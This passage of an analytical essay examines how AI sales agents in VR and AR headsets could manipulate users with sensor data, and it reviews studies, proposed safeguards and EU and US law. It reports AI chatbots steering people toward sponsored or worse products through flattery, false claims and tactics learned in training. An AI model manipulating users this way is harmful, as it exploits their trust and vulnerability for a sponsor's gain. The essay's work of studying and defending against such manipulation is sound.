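A customer knows roughly what a human salesperson can see, and can hide their reactions accordingly. Few people know what a headset can infer from their eyes, and nobody can control their pupils at will. Software has other advantages, such as a memory that every character on a platform can share. It also works at a much larger scale. If a trick increases sales by one percentage point, a salesperson who meets 1,000 customers a year makes ten extra sales, while an agent that meets ten million makes 100,000. The moral case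 against such agents can therefore rest on concealment and scale, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than a human's.

### Earlier fears about new media

Critics might also dismiss these worries as another panic about a new medium. Madary and Metzinger themselves trace the pattern back to Plato, who recorded doubts about the written word, and they mention the printing press, photography and film. They expect VR to produce both great art and rubbish.

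This history is a good reason to distrust sweeping predictions, such as Pashentsev and Sebekin's claim that influence in metaverses will become "extremely effective", but not to dismiss as "media panic" specific predictions that researchers can check. In 2016, Madary and Metzinger predicted that people's movements in VR would act as a "kinematic fingerprint", and seven years later the study of Beat Saber players supported this. Madary and Metzinger also suggested that heavy VR use makes reality feel unreal, but this doesn't yet have comparable support.

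### Children and people in distress

A tactic that barely affects most adults may work much better on someone who is young, frightened or desperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people with less knowledge or experience are easier to trick, while those in financial or emotional trouble are easier to pressure. Some tactics also make people more vulnerable. If an agent teaches someone to doubt their own judgement, they will depend more on its advice.

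Distress may also be temporary, so the timing of a message matters. Susser and colleagues describe an advertisement for a psychiatrist that reaches people with suspected depression only at the times of day when they feel worst. In their view, a plain advertisement on a health website would be unobjectionable, but the timing makes this one manipulative. They also mention a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertising.

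*The Hidden Puppet Master* lists three things that make an influence more serious: the user's vulnerability, an action that is hard to reverse, and unequal power. A simulated dead parent who advises a grieving son to sell the family home could involve all three. Madary and Metzinger think that meeting a virtual version of a dead person might help in therapy but could also cause profound trauma. The character can hurt a grieving user who knows it isn't the real parent, just as the virtual Milgram experiment caused stress in participants who knew that nobody felt the shocks.

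Researchers know least about the people at greatest risk. Madary and Metzinger's code rules out VR experiments on anyone who cannot give informed consent. They also warn users that long-term studies will leave out children and people with hidden mental illness, some of whom don't know they are vulnerable. The exclusion is humane, but it makes a finding of "no harm on average" weak evidence about a lonely twelve-year-old, whose family companies may still sell the product to. The few studies of children, such as the one on false memories, are too small to provide the missing evidence.

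### When the user wants to change

Influence on a vulnerable person isn't always a threat. Someone with a fear of spiders may want a virtual therapist to detect rising panic and slow down, since treatment might otherwise be less effective and more frightening. A virtual insurance agent might also adjust to a person's reactions, but the therapy patient chose the goal and knows that the therapist is trying to change them.

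Consent still has to be specific. A patient who agrees to VR treatment for a fear of spiders has not agreed to be sold a premium subscription while frightened. Madary and Metzinger say that researchers should tell participants in VR experiments that the effects on their behaviour may last and that some risks may be unknown, and should avoid giving patients false hope about experimental treatments.

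Health coaching is less clear-cut because the user may share only part of the operator's goal. Susser and colleagues consider a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. They think this is plausibly manipulative, since it works outside people's awareness, but they allow that the benefit may justify it. A virtual coach could ask users before trying to steer them. A user might welcome being steered towards fruit but not towards the sponsor's brand of vitamins, and might want the coach to stop when they have had a bad day. An operator that earns a commission on the vitamins has a reason not to ask.

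## Protections in design, by users and in law

Operators can profit from steering users without their consent, so some protection has to come from elsewhere, through rules on how agents work or through users' own resistance. Such measures can restrict the software, for example by withholding the pupil data it would use to detect a user's reactions, or try to change how the user responds, for example with a warning.

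### Where each protection acts

Most of the rules for operators and device makers in the table are proposals by Rosenberg.

| Protection | What it interrupts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on sensing, or a mode that works without it | Reading the user's reactions | Anything the user says aloud |
| Deleting sensor data after use | Learning about a user from one session to the next | Adjustments within a conversation |
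| Ban on optimising persuasion from live reactions | Choosing the next message to suit a reaction | A good argument that works on most people |
| Visible marks on sponsored agents and objects | Concealment | Influence that works even when people know about it |
| Ban on copying the user's face, voice or manner | Artificial resemblance | Wording, flattery and group pressure |
| Warnings and training | The user's response | Tactics that the warning system or the user misses |

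Rosenberg argues that AR glasses have to monitor their wearer's location and behaviour to work but don't have to keep the data, so the law shouldn't let platforms store it. He also argues that users should know whenever a system monitors their emotions or bodies. Under his proposals, sponsored objects could be marked with a glow or shimmer, and a virtual salesperson would have to look different from a human one, announce when it was promoting something and name the sponsor.

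Marks work better for things that software adds than for things it hides. In one of Rosenberg's examples, pedestrians see a virtual construction fence in place of a homeless encampment. If the fence glows, they know it is virtual but not what is behind it. They would also need a button that removes every alteration at once.

A mode without sensing is hard to provide because headsets can't work without head tracking, and Meta's upcoming VR glasses will also need eye tracking for their controls. Such a device could still use gaze to select menu items without passing the gaze data to a sales agent. The mode would also have to offer the same features at the same price, or users might give up their privacy to keep the full experience.

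The evidence supports some of these rules better than others. Photographs of blended faces influenced voters, which is a reason to ban such faces, but copying users' gestures has not reliably made virtual agents more persuasive. Rosenberg at one point suggests regulating copied gestures rather than banning them, because they could also help tutors and personal assistants, but concludes that they should be banned in conversational agents.

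Limits on sensing would also not affect the best-documented influence. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books, for example, had no sensors. For now, the case for such limits is mainly precautionary.

### What a ban on feedback loops would cover

Rosenberg's most direct proposal is a ban on live feedback loops, but such a loop is difficult to define. An AI sales agent that hears "that's too expensive" and mentions a cheaper product has detected a reaction and adjusted its tactics, as any competent shop assistant would. A ban that covered this would cover nearly every conversation with a seller's agent.

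Lawmakers could limit the ban on live adjustment to adjustment based on involuntary signals, such as pupil size and heart rate. But models that take in speech directly receive a customer's words and nervous tone together, so the rule would have to specify how they may use the tone. Lawmakers could instead ban adjustment that serves a sponsor and allow adjustment that serves the user, but a fitness coach that earns a commission serves both. A ban on live adjustment would also not cover manipulative behaviour that a model learns during training, as in the study with simulated users.

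A workable rule might bar operators from using involuntary reactions to choose a sales or political message unless the user had asked them to. An auditor could check this by having volunteers talk to the agent, then replaying the conversations with somebody else's sensor data. If the message changed by more than it normally varies between runs, the sensor data was influencing it.

Such rules would cost money. Keeping sensor data on the device means doing more computing there, which is hard in lightweight glasses. Small developers would find audits harder to afford than Meta would. Platforms would also lose some advertising income and might charge more for their hardware.

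The rules could also remove benefits, since virtual therapists and tutors use feedback loops too, though a ban limited to sales and politics would not affect them. In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, Grady (2022) made a broader objection to a draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have banned "subliminal techniques" that cause physical or psychological harm. Grady called fears of AI mind control unfounded and argued that the ban would hold back legitimate uses and was unnecessary because other laws already protected people. This criticism is reasonable for a rule about subliminal messages, since there is little evidence that they influence people, but it is weaker for rules on conversation, where the evidence of influence is much stronger.

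### What happens when people recognise a tactic

Marks and warnings rely on people resisting influence once they notice it. The best-known account of this is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people gradually learn how sellers operate and come to interpret their tactics differently. Shoppers who recognise "Only one left" as an attempt to hurry them, rather than as information about stock, can discount it. The model predicts that recognising a tactic increases resistance, though not in every case, since someone can recognise a sales pitch and still want the product.

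Disclosure can fail because a customer overlooks the label, doesn't connect it with what the agent is doing, or finds the argument convincing anyway. Neither the "Sponsored" label on the book chatbot nor disclosure of the heart-rate sensing clearly protected people.

Recognising manipulation may also do little on its own to protect users. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who realised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product. It also cites five studies in which training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when it included a reminder to think about accuracy.

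### A dog that barks at manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues then tested whether warnings during a conversation work better. They asked 150 Americans to use a text chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. They had planted ten manipulative turns in the chats. For example, the chatbot flattered the user, claimed to remember the smell of bread, or praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour.

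A second AI model read the chat and controlled a cartoon dog beside it. In two of the five groups, the dog barked when the model detected manipulation, and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a question about it. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two other groups learned about the tactics beforehand, and one of these groups also wrote an example. The last group had no protection.

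| Group of 30 people | Steered choices in which people followed the chatbot | Manipulative messages that people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect on people's choices. It reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, calculated from the published averages and spreads. In the hotel choice, 13% of this group picked the worse deal, compared with 50% of those without protection. But the experiment doesn't show that this warning works better than the other protections, because the four protected groups did not differ significantly from one another.

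People rarely flagged manipulative messages, and 80% never flagged one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes, which would challenge the persuasion knowledge model. But flagging is a poor measure of recognition when the software's dog has already barked a warning, since people may see no reason to report what they have just been told. Better evidence for their conclusion is that people who received the dismissable warning did not report more manipulation afterwards than the unprotected group did.

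The dog was also often wrong. On average, the dismissable version missed about one of the ten planted manipulations and barked at about four of the 18 other messages. The dog might have worked by making people warier in general. The study measured compliance only for choices that the chatbot was steering, so the results don't show whether people also rejected good advice. An experiment could test whether general wariness explains the effect by making the dog bark at random for some participants.

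The chat was in text on a web page, so the result doesn't yet apply to VR. In VR, a monitor would need access to the agent's speech and perhaps to the whole scene, and only the platform might be able to give that access. A platform that earned money from the agent would have little reason to do so. People also get used to repeated warnings, and a user who talked to agents all day might soon ignore the dog.

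### Playing the part of a language model

Training could help people without software monitoring their conversations. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose whichever of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. Some examples deal with persuasion, including how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

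In the experiment, 274 people either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without offering any cause, and the third helped people choose a hotel while prioritizing "Featured" ones.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, which is a smaller drop than 42% in the number of people persuaded. If half of a group would otherwise be persuaded, the figure implies a fall to about 37%. The confidence interval is wide, so the true result for such a group could be anywhere from 25% to almost 50%. Participants also knew that the situations were simulated and that they would not lose any money.

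All three agents, including the one raising money for charity, persuaded a smaller share of the people who took the tutorial. The tutorial may therefore make people harder to persuade in general, including by a health coach giving good advice. People who took the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful. Fan and colleagues see this as a sign of better judgement, but that is doubtful because the agent was promoting particular hotels and they classed 23% of its sentences as using biased information.

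It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but neither those ratings nor trust in AI explained the drop in persuasion. The agents used only text, and people met them straight after the tutorial, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tutorial would help against a character in VR or whether its effect would last until the next day.

### What people say they would accept

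Companies would have a stronger commercial reason to add protections if people refused to use unsafe agents. *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents* (Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed 1,036 people in Germany about talking to software in XR. Each person read about one version of the software. The versions differed in setting (VR or mixed reality), in type of agent (simple voice commands or a language model) and in where they processed speech (on the headset, on the user's own server or in a company's cloud).

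Bozkir and Kasneci conclude that people generally accept the technology, but participants' intention to use it averaged 2.8 on a five-point scale, just below neutral. Participants expected to enjoy it (about 4.0) and find it easy to use (3.8). Their concern about security and privacy averaged 3.7. Those who had owned XR glasses were less willing to use such agents than those who had not.

The survey found no significant difference between the versions, even between a headset that kept speech data on the device and one that sent it to a company. If buyers don't care where their speech data goes, manufacturers gain little by paying for the more private design. But participants only read descriptions and may not have given much thought to where the data went.

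Survey respondents worried most about location data, video and audio. Eye tracking ranked fifth of 12 data types and heart rate ninth, although researchers have used heart rate to adapt persuasion. The survey didn't ask about sponsored agents, so respondents' acceptance of an assistant doesn't show that they would accept an agent that tries to sell them things.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

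The law that comes closest to Rosenberg's concerns is the EU's AI Act of 2024. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or does so in practice, by noticeably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
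2. It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
3. The result is significant harm, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The Act's recitals are explanatory notes that guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. The note on manipulation, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, names virtual reality and brain–machine interfaces as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they allow more control over what people perceive. Under the recital, harm can be financial and can build up over time, and a company need not have intended it. Lawful advertising is not automatically manipulative, and lawful psychological treatment is exempt.

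Because the ban requires significant harm, it could cover hidden tactics that push someone into a ruinous loan, but usually not the same tactics used to sell a cup of coffee. The second condition, that the tactic changed the person's decision, is hard to prove for one customer because nobody can observe what that customer would have done otherwise. A regulator with the operator's records could compare large groups of customers who met the agent with the tactic switched on or off.

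The ban became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under that ban or the Act's others.

### Rules on disclosure and emotion recognition

The Act also requires companies to disclose some uses of AI. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, and those that use deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

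The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover immersive settings. A realistic character in VR or AR does not count as obviously artificial, but a character in a single-player game may. One clear notice at the start is usually enough. In riskier situations, such as long immersive conversations, financial advice or AI companions, the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary.

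The guidelines also require AI agents to disclose whom they act for, much as Rosenberg proposes for virtual salespeople. The article itself doesn't mention this requirement, and the guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them.

The Commission applies the deepfake rule to realistic people, objects and events that could plausibly exist, even if they don't copy anyone or anything in particular. A photorealistic queue outside a restaurant would probably count, but a dragon on a desk would not. The rule could also cover Rosenberg's coffeehouse couple. It is less clear whether the duty to announce an AI agent would apply to them, because a user who only overhears the couple may not be interacting with them in the legal sense.

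The EU AI Act bans some uses of emotion recognition and regulates the rest. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that companies may not use AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings extra duties such as managing risks and providing human oversight. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed those duties.

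| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people about AI agents, emotion recognition and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |

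A shop in the EU that reads its customers' emotions has to tell them so under the AI Act, but it doesn't have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. The notice doesn't have to explain why the shop reads emotions. Fines for breaking the disclosure rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

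### Privacy and consumer law

Older EU laws fill some of these gaps. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and limits that use to specific purposes. A company that tracks users' pupils to keep a display in focus can't simply reuse the data to sell cars. People can also object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company must then stop. For sales, this is close to a legal right to a mode without sensing, but users have to know about the sensing to object.

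The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone. Pupil measurements that a company uses only to guide a sales pitch may not qualify, unless they also reveal something about the person's health.

Consumer law deals with concealment more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions, which can include hiding a message's commercial purpose. It also lists practices that are always unfair, including a trader falsely posing as a consumer. A carmaker that paid for the coffeehouse couple would probably break this rule whether or not the couple used any sensors.

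### An agent that sells cars by watching pupils

Suppose a carmaker pays a glasses company to show customers in the EU a lifelike AI salesperson. The glasses measure each customer's pupils, and the salesperson talks more about whatever seems to widen them. How EU law treats this depends on how the company does it.

| What the agent or its operator does | Likely position in the EU in December 2026 |
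|---|---|
| Lets the customer think the agent is human | Forbidden |
| Hides the carmaker's payment | Forbidden if this is likely to affect the customer's decision |
| Infers excitement from pupil size without saying so | Forbidden |
| Does the same with clear notice and valid consent, and makes only truthful arguments | Probably allowed |
| Uses pupil size to choose the next sentence without classifying any emotion | Unclear |
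| Uses hidden pressure to sell a car loan that the customer can't afford | Forbidden if a regulator can prove the conditions of the manipulation ban |

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers systems that respond to biometric data without naming an emotion, and these may be the easiest systems to build. A model could learn that a certain sentence sells more cars when a customer's pupils have just widened, without labelling the customer as excited. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A regulator could argue that predicting a purchase means inferring an intention, while the company could reply that the model only matches pupil measurements to sentences. The GDPR would apply in either case.

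Responsibility might also be unclear. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement but does not control how the agency uses AI does not have the duties of an AI user. The carmaker might argue that only the glasses company had to tell customers about the sensing.

### The same agent in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its federal ban on deceptive trade practices could cover a hidden sponsor. A 2018 California law bars companies from using a bot to sell something online while deliberately misleading people about its artificial identity. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it is unclear whether it covers a character in someone's glasses. A 2025 Maine law requires a clear notice when consumers might mistake an AI chatbot used in commerce for a human.

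State laws on manipulation are narrower. Texas bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so the ban doesn't affect ordinary car sales. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires disclosure that they are AI when users could mistake them for people, but it excludes bots used only for customer service.

Illinois requires written consent before a company collects certain biometric identifiers, including iris scans and face geometry, and lets people sue over violations. Pupil size isn't on the list, but a company whose glasses measure it would still need consent if the glasses also scanned a customer's iris to identify them.

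Several states also protect neural data, meaning information from measuring the nervous system. Most of these laws probably don't cover pupil measurements, even though nerves control the pupils. Colorado's covers neural data only when a company uses it for identification. Connecticut's covers only measurements of the brain and spinal cord. California's also covers nerves elsewhere in the body but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, which probably includes camera images of pupils. Montana's expressly excludes pupil dilation.
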